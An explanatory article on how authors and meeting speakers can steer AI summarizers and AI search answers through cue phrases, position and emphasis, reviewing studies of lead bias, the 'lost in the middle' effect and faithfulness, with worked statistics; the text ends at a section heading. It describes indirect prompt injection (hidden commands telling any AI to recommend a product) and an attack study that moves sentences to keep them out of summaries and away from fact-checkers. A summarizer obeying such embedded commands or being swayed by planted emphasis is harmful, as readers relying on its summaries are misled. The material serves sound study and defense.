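# How authors can steer AI summaries through wording, position and emphasis

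## How authors write for AI summarizers, and how the effect is measured

An AI summarizer is a large language model asked to shorten one or more texts. Such models now write up meetings, condense reports and articles, and compose the answers in AI search engines. Readers often see only the summary, so the people behind the original text have a reason to care what it includes. An author, meaning anyone who controls a source text or speaks in a transcript, has no access to the model or its instructions but can change the source's wording, order or format so that the summarizer keeps, drops or stresses certain points. This is content shaping, and it can be done entirely in visible text.

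In October 2025, two security specialists, Evron and Schneier (2025), predicted in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that some people in meetings would begin to tailor what they say to the AI notetaker more than to their colleagues. They called this AI summarization optimization, after the search engine optimization that website owners have practiced for decades. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, Bussewitz (2026) explains for the Associated Press that an AI notetaker is an application or device that records, transcribes and summarizes conversations. It can deliver a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long call. Fortune (2026) describes these tools as a staple of virtual calls.

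The techniques they list are simple. A speaker uses cue phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", keeps statements short, repeats them where possible, sets up a contrast ("this, not that"), and talks early in the meeting or when the topic is changing. One of their examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun." The opening words label the gains as important. The contrast marks the overrun as something a summary can omit, and "temporary" makes it seem smaller if the summary does include it.

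Evron and Schneier add that speakers can echo the headings of the notes, since many tools produce sections called "Key Takeaways" or "Action Items". Speakers can guess the headings from what vendors publish. Zoom's *How an AI note-taker can help you save time and stay focused* describes a summary by topic, a quick recap at the top, and a list of next steps or action items. The prompts behind such notes can be just as easy to guess. *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark for meeting understanding, prompts GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for a concise summary of the key discussion points, decisions and outcomes, and separately for every action item. Someone who begins a sentence with "the decision is" has used the prompt's vocabulary without seeing it. In the benchmark's richer conditions, the model also receives its own summaries of earlier meetings, so a point that gets into one week's notes may be given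 to the model again the next week.

Evron and Schneier were making a forecast. They wrote that one "can expect" such behavior, but offered no survey or documented case. They also wrote that research confirms the techniques work, which is a separate question from whether people use them. One fair objection is that none of this is new. In the comments on *AI Summarization Optimization*, their essay as reposted on Schneier on Security, one reader pointed out that speakers already kept a point short and repeated it when they wanted people to remember it. Another, who had taken minutes at fractious faculty meetings for years, described closing each agenda item by stating the takeaway and action items aloud. This reader now does the same for Zoom's AI summary, but openly, restating the point if the majority disagrees and posting a link to the recording afterwards. The wording is the kind Evron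 and Schneier worry about, but everyone in the room knows why the speaker is using it and can object.

### From source text to summary

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, one token is about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can work with at once, including the instructions, the source and the summary. The meeting transcripts in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of what models keep as their summaries get shorter, averaged 10,837 words, or roughly 14,000 tokens. Current models can take in a whole transcript of that size, so the limited space in the summary has to be divided among statements from the entire meeting.

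The model writes its summary one token at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Training determines how the model computes these weights. They depend on each token, its context and its position, so wording and position in the source can affect the summary.

The two basic kinds of summary are extractive and abstractive. To make an extractive summary, a program labels each sentence in the source 1 or 0 and copies the sentences labeled 1. An abstractive summary is new text that a model generates word by word. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) illustrates both with a news story about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda. The extractive version opens with the article's own words "Tough challenge", because the program selected the sentence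 that contained them. The abstractive version covers much the same event without those words. Readers of an extractive summary therefore see the author's phrasing, while in an abstractive summary that phrasing may influence which facts the model chooses even if it doesn't appear.

Large language models mostly write abstractive summaries, but a notetaker can combine extraction and abstraction. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at Microsoft that did so with small, specially trained models. One model read each utterance with about ten utterances of context and classified whether it was a key point or an action item. Another rewrote the selected utterances in the third person, so that Serena's "I will finish this by Friday" became a note that Serena would finish the slides by Friday. Utterances that the first model did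 not select got no note of their own in the highlights. To get a note in the highlights of such a system, a speaker has to say something that the classifier labels a key point or an action item, and these labels are almost word for word the cue phrases on Evron and Schneier's list. A single large model that does everything in one pass also has to choose what to include, but not in a separate, visible step.

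An AI search engine retrieves web pages before the model summarizes them. The operator collects and indexes pages in advance. When a user asks something, the system turns the question into one or more searches, ranks pages or passages by how well they match in words or meaning, and places the best few in the model's context window. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations. A page that is never retrieved cannot influence the answer, so a web author needs the system to retrieve the page and the model to use it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the editing of pages so that AI search engines retrieve, use or cite them more.

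### When the signals were written rules

Researchers have worked on automatic summarization since the 1950s. The first programs looked for sentences with clusters of frequent words, on the theory that a text repeats words related to its subject. Word frequency alone soon proved a poor clue. In *New methods in automatic extracting* (Journal of the ACM, 1969), Edmundson kept it as one signal ("key words") and added cue words, words from the title and headings, and the location of the sentence.

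Each signal was an explicit rule, and lecture notes from the University of Helsinki describe two of them. Under the cue rule, a sentence gained weight from bonus words such as "significant" and "verified" and lost weight from stigma words such as "hardly" and "impossible". Under the location rule, weight depended on whether a passage stood at the beginning, middle or end of its paragraph or of the document, and whether it belonged to a prominent section such as the introduction or conclusion. Other lists from the same line of research penalized the hedging words "perhaps" and "unclear". Stevens's *Automatic Indexing*, a survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, describes the system as a set of word lists, including a Cue Dictionary of function words and a Title Glossary of content words from the title, subtitles and headings.

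Programs of this family give each sentence a weighted sum of its signals and print the sentences with the highest totals:

score = a × cue + b × key + c × title + d × location

Edmundson's system let the researcher vary the influence of its four components and compare the resulting extracts with ones people had made by hand. Edmundson found that the three added components improved the extracts more than word frequency did.

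Cue words and location helped because writers flag what matters and put it in predictable places. These signals are usually reliable, but an author can fake them. Anyone who had Edmundson's dictionary and weights could have worked out by hand how many points the word "significant" would add to a sentence.

Nobody can do that calculation for a current model. Zhang and colleagues recount that summarization research moved in the 2010s from hand-made features to neural networks that learned from pairs of documents and summaries, and then to large language models that summarize on request with no such specific training. If a current model favors sentences with "key takeaway" in them, that preference is somewhere in its learned parameters, not in a rule that someone wrote down. Asking the model does not help much either. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* reports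 that when models rated the importance of topics directly, the ratings did not match what the same models kept in their summaries. The models' choices also agreed only weakly with the ratings of 18 human experts, so authors cannot safely rely on their own sense of what is important. They have to experiment by changing one thing in the source and checking whether the summary changes.

### What the author controls

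A speaker in a meeting chooses how to word a statement, how confident to sound, when to say it and how often to repeat it. Someone writing a document or web page also controls the order of the whole text and its formatting, including headings, lists, bold type and capitals. Neither controls the model, its instructions, the length of the summary or what else is in the context window. Speakers also don't fully control their own text, because the notetaker works from an automatic transcript, and Evron and Schneier note that transcription errors can alter what reaches the summary.

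Content shaping is different from hidden instructions, which are text in a source addressed to the model as a command, such as a line in white type on a web page telling any AI to recommend the product. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the sentence means to a human reader. "The key outcome was overwhelmingly positive client feedback", another of Evron and Schneier's example sentences, is a claim about the client that a colleague can dispute, whereas a command to the model contains no claim about the subject of the text.

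The test distinguishes kinds of text better than it distinguishes their effects on a model. Evron and Schneier cite recent work in which models could not reliably tell embedded instructions from ordinary content, especially when the phrasing imitated cues of importance. A speaker who says "action item: legal reviews the contract by Friday" is labeling an ordinary statement, and the model may respond to the label. The distinction still matters for defense, because a filter can find and delete commands, but deleting every sentence that declares something important would remove mostly sincere statements.

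### The inclusion effect as a paired difference

To find out whether a cue phrase works, an experimenter needs two versions of the same source that differ only in the cue phrase. The inclusion effect is the change in the probability that a fact appears in the summary when one feature of the source changes and the rest stays fixed. For transcript i, let p(i, marked) be the probability that the summary contains the fact when the statement carries the cue phrase, and p(i, unmarked) the probability when it does not. The inclusion effect is the average, over all transcripts, of

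p(i, marked) − p(i, unmarked)

The model, instructions and requested length have to be the same for both versions. Adding "the key takeaway is" also lengthens the statement and pushes everything after it back by a few words, so a careful experimenter adds a neutral phrase of similar length to the unmarked version. The requested length can also hide the effect of a cue phrase. If a fact already appears in every 200-word summary, the phrase can't make it appear more often, and if the fact never appears in a 10-word summary, the test may show no effect either.

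The experimenter also needs a rule for when a summary "contains" a fact, since an abstractive summary will rarely repeat the author's words. One reusable method, from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, is to split each document's content into small claims and have a separate model judge whether the summary entails each one (1) or not (0). A fact with several parts can then score between 0 and 1, according to the share of its claims that the summary entails.

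As an invented example, suppose an experimenter takes 40 meeting transcripts, picks one statement in each, and has a model summarize each transcript twice, once with the statement unmarked and once with "the key takeaway is" in front of it. The statement appears in the summary for 12 transcripts when it is unmarked and for 19 when it is marked.

| | Marked: in the summary | Marked: not in the summary | Total |
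|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked: in the summary | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Unmarked: not in the summary | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 40 |

Inclusion rose from 30% to 47.5%, so the estimated inclusion effect is (10 − 3) / 40, or 17.5 percentage points. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which is the odds of inclusion with the mark divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Here the ratio is 19/21 divided by 12/28, or about 2.1. The effect seems strong by either measure.

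The table supports it less well than one might think. In 27 of the 40 transcripts the mark made no difference, and those transcripts carry no information about its direction. The evidence is in the other 13, where the statement gained a place 10 times and lost one 3 times. If the cue phrase did nothing, gains and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails. An exact sign test asks how often 13 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction:

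p = 2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 8,192 ≈ 0.09

If the cue phrase had no effect, a result this lopsided would still occur about one time in eleven (p ≈ 0.09). That is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out an effect. With twice as many transcripts and the same proportions, 20 gains and 6 losses, p would fall to about 0.009.

With 40 transcripts, the choice of test matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard formula for paired comparisons, which computes the standard error of the per-item differences. Applied to the invented data, it gives a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% interval from just above zero to about 35 points, which would barely count as significant. But the formula relies on a large-sample approximation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies to samples of more than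 about 100 items, so the exact test is safer here.

Pairing is useful because transcripts differ so much. A missed deadline may be the main event of one meeting and a minor detail in another, and comparing each transcript with itself removes those differences. If the experimenter had treated the same results as two separate groups of 40, the standard error would have been about 11 points.

### Why each version needs repeated runs

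Another weakness of the invented experiment is that it uses only one summary per version. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Two summaries of the same transcript can therefore differ. If a statement has a 50% chance of inclusion with or without the cue phrase, a single pair of runs will look like a gain a quarter of the time and like a loss another quarter, although the phrase has no effect.

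Outputs can still vary between runs at temperature zero, when the model should always take the most probable token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times. The number of different outputs was 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero and nearly 99% at 0.7. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) attributes the variation at temperature zero to rounding in parallel hardware and to differences between the machines that handle a request. One changed token near the beginning then alters everything that follows. Users cannot set the temperature on some models, such as GPT-5 (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

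Nicholson counted differences in wording, but two summaries can word the same facts differently. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* is more relevant because it measured whether repeated runs included the same claims. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, each wrote five summaries of every document at each length, at a temperature of 0.3. On meeting transcripts, the runs agreed fairly well about which claims to include, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement fell slightly as summaries got longer, and the researchers suspect this is due to moderately important topics that appear in some summaries and not others. A cue phrase would probably have the most effect on those topics, so its effect is hard to measure with single runs.

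The remedy is to summarize each version several times and use the share of summaries that contain the fact. A transcript where the statement appears in 2 of 5 unmarked summaries and 4 of 5 marked ones then contributes a difference of 0.4, where a single pair of runs could only have given −1, 0 or 1. With n transcripts and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated effect is

(V + R / K) / n

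where V is how much the true effect varies from one transcript to the next and R is the random variation between runs, added up over the two versions. More runs shrink only the second term. In a worked case from Miller, which concerns a model's score on a test, going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After that only more items help, or in this case more transcripts.

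How much pairing and averaging help depends on the data. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With single answers and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and it is an open question whether the same holds for summaries.

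Five runs on 40 transcripts produce 200 summaries per version, but these are not 200 independent results, because the five summaries of one transcript share everything peculiar to that transcript. Treating them as independent understates the error, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes a correction for this. The experimenter should average within each transcript first and then compare the 40 averages. Several statements taken from one meeting are not independent either. For a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

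Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. Suppose, for example, that inclusion depended on a single choice between two tokens. A cue phrase that raised the chance of inclusion from 45% to 55% would then, at temperature zero, appear to turn "never" into "always", while one that raised it from 10% to 40% would appear to have no effect. To learn how a notetaker behaves, an experimenter should test it at the settings its users get.

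A last check, the null test, requires only more runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test, which compares two samples from the same model when no true effect exists. To apply it to a cue phrase, a researcher would summarize the unmarked transcripts a second time and analyze the new batch as if it were the marked one. If two unmarked batches can differ by seven summaries out of 40, a marked and an unmarked batch could differ by that much even if the cue phrase had no effect.

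## Position: what comes first, in the middle and last

Evron and Schneier advise speakers to talk early in a meeting, which assumes that a summarizer gives more weight to what comes first. Position bias is a model's tendency to use information more or less depending on where it appears in the input. Lead bias is position bias in favor of the beginning.

Authors only partly control where a point appears in the material an AI summarizes. A report writer decides which point comes first, and a speaker can raise a point in the first five minutes or the last. But when an AI search engine summarizes ten web pages, their order depends on the retrieval system's ranking and on how the operator arranges the results in the context window. A page with its key sentence at the top can still come seventh. Most experiments on position move whole documents, so most of the evidence concerns an order that authors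 do not choose.

### Why position could matter

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own attention step. In most current models, a restriction called the causal mask lets a token draw on itself and on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Within a single layer, the last token can draw equally on everything before it, so the mask gives the first token no advantage at the end of the text. The advantage begins in the second layer, because every token by then contains information from the tokens before it. Information from the first token therefore reaches the last one both directly and through all the tokens in between.

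Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a simplified model made only of attention layers, influence concentrates exponentially on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text is about. With many layers, such a model would hardly use the end of a text. Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's content past the attention step unchanged and add it to the result, so the last token keeps much of its own content through every layer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, treated each layer as a weighted mixture of this unchanged content and the attention step.

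This example uses a text of three tokens, each spreading its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The figures are each token's share of influence on the final position. The last row weights the copy and the attention step equally.

| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
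| Three layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In the last row the middle token has the least influence. This is the U-shaped curve, which researchers also call "lost in the middle". For long texts Chowdhury derived a formula for the attention-only case. If x is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers is proportional to

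(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

In a 24-layer model without residual connections, a passage's influence on the output rises steeply towards the start of the text and is almost zero halfway through. Residual connections raise influence in the middle well above that, but it stays lower than at the start and end.

Chowdhury then measured how strongly each of 2,048 positions affected the final one in Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, before any training, when its weights were still random. The U-shape was already there, so training cannot have caused it, and the ranking of positions matched the theory almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). After ordinary training, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times as much influence as the least influential, up from about 100 times. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that accounting for residual connections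 cut the mismatch between predicted and measured influence by about 85% across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Chowdhury warns that these ratios do not directly measure how well a model retrieves information. A trained model can learn to attend strongly to a relevant passage in the middle. In the trained Qwen2, influence also spiked where one document ended and another began, and Chowdhury argues that influence forms a small U-shape within each stretch between such boundaries. If larger models behave the same way, the first sentence of each section, not only of the whole text, might have some advantage.

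A second proposed cause is position encoding, the part of the model that represents how far apart two tokens are. Common encodings give nearby tokens more weight, which favours the end of the source because the model writes its summary after it. Wu and colleagues worked out how this effect competes with the causal mask. If an encoding weakens attention exponentially with distance at a rate m, then after t layers the most influential token is about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. A stronger encoding moves that point towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the beginning. In tests on small models trained to look up one of eight items, extra layers strengthened the preference for the beginning and position encodings partly offset it. In Chowdhury's untrained network, however, removing the widely used rotary encoding made no difference, so encodings may matter only once a model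 has learned to use them.

The third explanation is training data. News stories put the main point first, and a model trained on them could learn that the opening usually belongs in the summary. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) explain lead bias this way in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*. Wu and colleagues tested an artificial version of the idea. Their small models developed a U-shaped curve when the answer came first in half the training examples and last in the other half, but not when it could be anywhere. This shows that training data can produce the curve, at least in small models. None of these studies retrained a large model without news to see whether lead bias went away, so the news explanation remains untested.

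The theories partly conflict. Chowdhury finds a U-shape with no training data, while the small models of Wu and colleagues produced one only with biased data. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues left residual connections out of their analysis. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) estimated how much each word in a ten-word window contributed to predicting the next word at each layer of four trained models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. The latest words became more important with depth. The first words had little importance and lost it with depth, although the causal-mask theory predicts that they should gain it. The pattern persisted when the researchers scrambled the words, so it comes from the models rather than the texts. Still, the next word usually depends on the few words just before it, whereas a summary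 of an hour-long meeting depends on much more than the last few words.

So there are good reasons to expect bias towards both ends, but none of them gives the size of the effect on a summary.

### Finding a fact in the middle

The U-shaped curve became well known through question-answering experiments that Nelson Liu and colleagues published in 2023. A model had to answer a question from a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle.

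Newer models do much better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents per question and the right one in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores. But most models still showed a faint U-shape, and DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points. The curves became flatter when DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

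This is good evidence that recent large models can find a fact wherever it appears, but weaker evidence about how they summarize. In the question-answering test, one document is relevant and 19 are not, and the question specifies what to look for. When summarizing, a model has many relevant facts and room for only some of them. It could find them all and still favor those that came first.

### Moving a sentence within one text

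Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) ran the experiments closest to the choices an author makes. They imagined an attacker who wants to keep a sentence out of a summary, for example to hide a false story from fact-checkers who rely on summaries. They took sets of documents, altered the opening sentences of the first document in each set, and checked whether those sentences still appeared in the summary. The table shows the share of summaries that included them, for sets of news stories.

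| Model | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Moved to the bottom of the document | Whole document moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.5% | 87.9% | 34.6% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9% | 75.8% | 16.4% | 11.9% |

For the three chatbots, moving the sentence had a far larger effect than rewording it. Moving it within the document lowered its inclusion rate by 57 to 79 percentage points, while replacing single words with synonyms lowered the rate by only 1 to 6. Results were similar for sets of scientific texts. GPT-3.5 included the opening sentence in 90.2% of summaries before the move and 39.6% after it. BART, an older model built for summarization, was as sensitive to order as the chatbots. Its inclusion rate for news fell from 87.4% to 10.9% when the document moved to the end.

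There are reasons to doubt these numbers, but if they held today, the order of a text would matter more than almost anything else its author could do. A rate above 90% is surprisingly high for an abstractive summary, so the check for whether a sentence was "included" probably accepted loose matches. The results also don't fit the U-shaped curve, since sentences from the last document almost disappeared when they should have done better than those from the middle. All three chatbots are long out of date, and no published study seems to have repeated the sentence move on a current model, although the experiment would cost little to run.

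Lead bias appears much smaller in a study that left its source texts in their original order. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of news interviews and Amazon reviews with the beginning, middle and end of their sources. Average similarity to the beginning was between 0.828 and 0.860, depending on the model and dataset, against 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The beginning had an advantage of at least 5% in only 4.0% to 7.6% of cases. Even this small difference may not be position bias, since people often open with their main point and a good summary would reflect that. Only an experiment that moves the same point around can separate position bias from good summarizing, so the 2024 design is worth repeating despite its flaws.

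The interviews are the nearest thing in this research to a meeting transcript. For meetings themselves, the advice to talk early rests on analogy.

### Faithfulness in long inputs

A summary can also include a point but distort it. Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the summary says, as distinct from coverage, which is whether the summary contains the points that matter. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) examined whether summaries are less faithful to material in the middle of the source.

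The researchers had to separate the two properties. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each faithful to a different one of five documents. Any single document supports only one of the five sentences, so the summary appears to be only 20% faithful when checked against it. The researchers therefore credited each sentence to the document that supported it best. They scored the sentences with MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim.

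The main experiments covered six datasets, most with five documents per summary, and models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. On four datasets, faithfulness was generally U-shaped, with the lowest scores for middle documents, though Mixtral's scores were skewed more towards the beginning. The pattern was less regular on the other two. On SummHay, where each summary covers 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle documents, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle than to the ends.

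Two of the four U-shaped datasets, ArXiv and PubMed, consist of single scientific articles that Wan and colleagues divided into sections, so the order is the author's own. But sections differ in more than position, and a methods section in the middle may be harder to summarize than an introduction. They therefore also rearranged the input, placing the documents most similar to a reference summary at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores were as follows.

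| Dataset | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (sections of one article) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (sections of one article) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that GPT-4o is generally most faithful with the original order or with the important documents in front. On four of the five datasets, it was more faithful with the important material last than first. The middle was the worst place on MultiNews and MultiXScience, as the U-shaped curve predicts, but the best on the two sets of scientific articles. The largest change from the original order was an improvement of 2.1 points, so this experiment gives an author arranging the sections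 of one text no reason to expect that order matters much.

Input length may explain some of the inconsistency. When the researchers added documents one at a time, faithfulness on PubMed and ArXiv fell and then recovered. They attribute this to a shift of focus towards the end once the input is long enough. MultiXScience, with about 800 words per input, showed a strong lead bias. On SummHay, where inputs average almost 88,000 words, GPT-4o scored 21.9 points higher with the important documents last. The best position could therefore depend on how much other text is in the context window, which a web author cannot know.

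Wan and colleagues tried four remedies with GPT-4o:

- **Focus prompts** told the model to concentrate on the top, middle or bottom documents. They helped moderately, but not reliably where intended. "Focus on the documents in the middle" improved faithfulness to the middle document on ArXiv and DiverseSumm, yet on PubMed the instruction to focus on the top did most for the middle.
- **Hierarchical merging** produced a summary of each document and then combined the summaries, either in pairs or all at once. It scored below the plain prompt on every dataset.
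- **Incremental updating** summarized the first document and revised the summary as each new one arrived. This was also worse than the plain prompt. The model tended either to keep its existing summary or to switch to the newest document, so the middle suffered again.
- **Calibration** summarized the documents in different orders and asked the model to combine the results. One would expect this to cancel out any effect of order, but it too scored below the plain prompt.

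The failure of the last three suggests that each extra round of summarizing adds errors, which can outweigh any gain in balance. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to reduce neglect of the middle through hierarchical merging also succeeded to varying degrees, depending on the task. Wan and colleagues did not carefully tune their prompts, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so a better version of these methods might do more.

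Automatic judges can also have position bias. When GPT-4o graded faithfulness with all the documents given at once, reordering them changed its agreement with human graders by up to 7.8 points. The main analysis avoided this problem by checking each document separately.

### Which article comes first

Two recent studies tested how document order affects AI summaries of political news, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 120 articles about abortion from American news outlets and labeled each by hand as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral. Ma grouped them into 40 triplets of similar-length articles, one from each category. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of each triplet, or 240 overviews in total.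 Each article came first in two of the six overviews of its triplet.

Ma compared every summary with each of its three source articles, using three automatic measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities, so it can recognize a paraphrase. SummaC uses a language-inference model to estimate whether passages of the article imply the sentences of the summary.

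Measured by BERTScore, summaries were closer to whichever article came first. The table shows how much an article's score gained from being placed first, and eta squared, the share of total variation in scores associated with position.

| Stance of the article | First compared with second place | First compared with third place | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | +0.038 | +0.028 | 0.072 |
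| Neutral | +0.027 | +0.028 | 0.071 |
| Opposes abortion rights | +0.024 | +0.021 | 0.038 |

All six gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The second and third articles did not differ reliably, so the results show an advantage for the first article rather than a steady decline or a U-shape. However, with three articles, only one was in the middle, which limits the test for a U-shape.

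Position accounted for about 4% to 7% of the variation. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between the articles, which a paired comparison would have removed. Judging by Ma's statistics, the test instead treated the 240 scores for each stance as independent, even though they came from only 40 articles.

ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no reliable effect. ROUGE-L came close to significance for articles supporting abortion rights (p = 0.055, eta squared 0.031). The largest eta squared for SummaC was 0.019. Ma's explanation is that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument without copying its sentences, and that BERTScore detects this but the other two measures do not.

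That is plausible, but BERTScore cannot confirm it. The score would rise if the summary took one more fact from the first article, if it gave the same facts more space, or if it wrote "pro-life" where another article had "anti-abortion". The score does not separate these changes, though they would mean quite different things to a reader. The other two measures could miss a real effect. A 200-word summary shares few long word sequences with a 1,000-word article, wherever the article is placed. For SummaC, Ma had to split each article into chunks and average over them, so a summary sentence fully supported by one chunk could still score low because the other chunks did not mention the subject. None of the three measures counts how many of an article's points reached the summary, which is what its author would want to know.

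Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that the order of the source articles had almost no effect on summaries. They collected 742 articles on 181 news events from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families summarized each event four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with a left, center or right article first. The researchers compared the last three orders with the random one on five measures of political fairness. None of the 195 tests was significant, and the average effect size was a Cohen's d of 0.061, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Word overlap between summaries and sources usually changed by less than 0.02.

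Huang and colleagues report p-values from 0.497 to 0.695, which is a strangely narrow range. If order had no effect, 195 tests should produce values scattered between 0 and 1, with about ten below 0.05 by chance. The published range may consist of averages. The small effect sizes and stable overlap scores are easier to interpret.

The studies have no models in common, so the choice of model could explain the difference, but only if Gemini 2.5 Flash behaves unlike all thirteen others, including Google's own Gemma models. Length is unlikely to explain it, because Ma's triplets contained roughly 900 to 4,800 words and Huang and colleagues kept their inputs below 5,000.

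The tasks differed more. Ma asked for a short overview, while Huang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive summary and usually got 250 to 400 words, which leaves room for more of each article. Huang and colleagues also used articles that all covered the same event. If four reports contain mostly the same facts, a model that relied heavily on the first would produce much the same summary whichever report came first. Ma's triplets shared a topic but not necessarily an event, so the choice of first article could change the content more.

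The largest difference is in what the researchers measured. Ma tested whether an article gains from moving to the front. Huang and colleagues calculated one score for the whole summary under each order, which can stay the same when the articles trade places. Suppose the first article always has a similarity of 0.53 with the summary and the other two have 0.50. The average is 0.51 in every order, although going first always helps. Equal Fairness, one of the fairness measures, has the same limitation because it is only the gap between the most and least represented political sides. A summary that is 60% left, 20% center and 20% right has a gap of 40 points, and so does one that is 20% left, 20% center and 60% right.

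The null result therefore shows that order did not make these summaries noticeably less balanced or less similar to their sources overall, but the first article could still have had an advantage. Ma's result shows some kind of advantage for one model and one topic, but not what the first article gained. Researchers could settle much of this with Huang and colleagues' summaries by splitting each article into separate claims and counting how many survived when the article came first and when it did not. If there is an advantage, a search engine operator could shuffle the pages before each summary, but a web author could benefit only by ranking higher.

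## Cue phrases, confident wording and repetition

The simplest advice for a speaker who cannot choose when to talk is to label the important point, changing "legal needs two more weeks" to "the key takeaway is that legal needs two more weeks". No published experiment seems to have added such a label to a source text and counted how often the point then appeared in the summary. There is evidence on related questions, such as which facts models keep as a summary gets shorter and which of two web pages their answers follow. It suggests that a label helps most when it matches what the prompt asks for, and that an authoritative tone helps less than many authors expect.

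### Why a label might work

One possible reason is training data. People often write "in conclusion" or "our main result is" just before a statement that a summary would repeat, and a model could learn this association from texts and their summaries. Edmundson wrote a similar association into his cue dictionary by hand. If current models have learned it, a cue phrase should help regardless of what the prompt asks for.

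A label could also match the prompt, as "the decision is" matches the summary prompt in *OSynth*. If so, its effect should vary with the task. "Action item" should help a great deal when the model lists action items, and much less when it outlines the meeting's topics, another task in the same benchmark.

Cue phrases might instead work because they resemble instructions. Developers train chat models to do what a user asks, and "note that" and "remember this" are phrased as requests. If so, commands should work better than descriptions such as "the main factor was", and prompting the model to treat the transcript only as material to summarize should weaken the effect.

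However, the summarizer does not always get the speaker's exact words. In the richest *OSynth* setup for OpenAI's models, a language model first corrects the automatic transcript turn by turn, using a list of the workspace's jargon. That step would probably not change "key takeaway", but a speaker has no way to check.

### The research behind the advice

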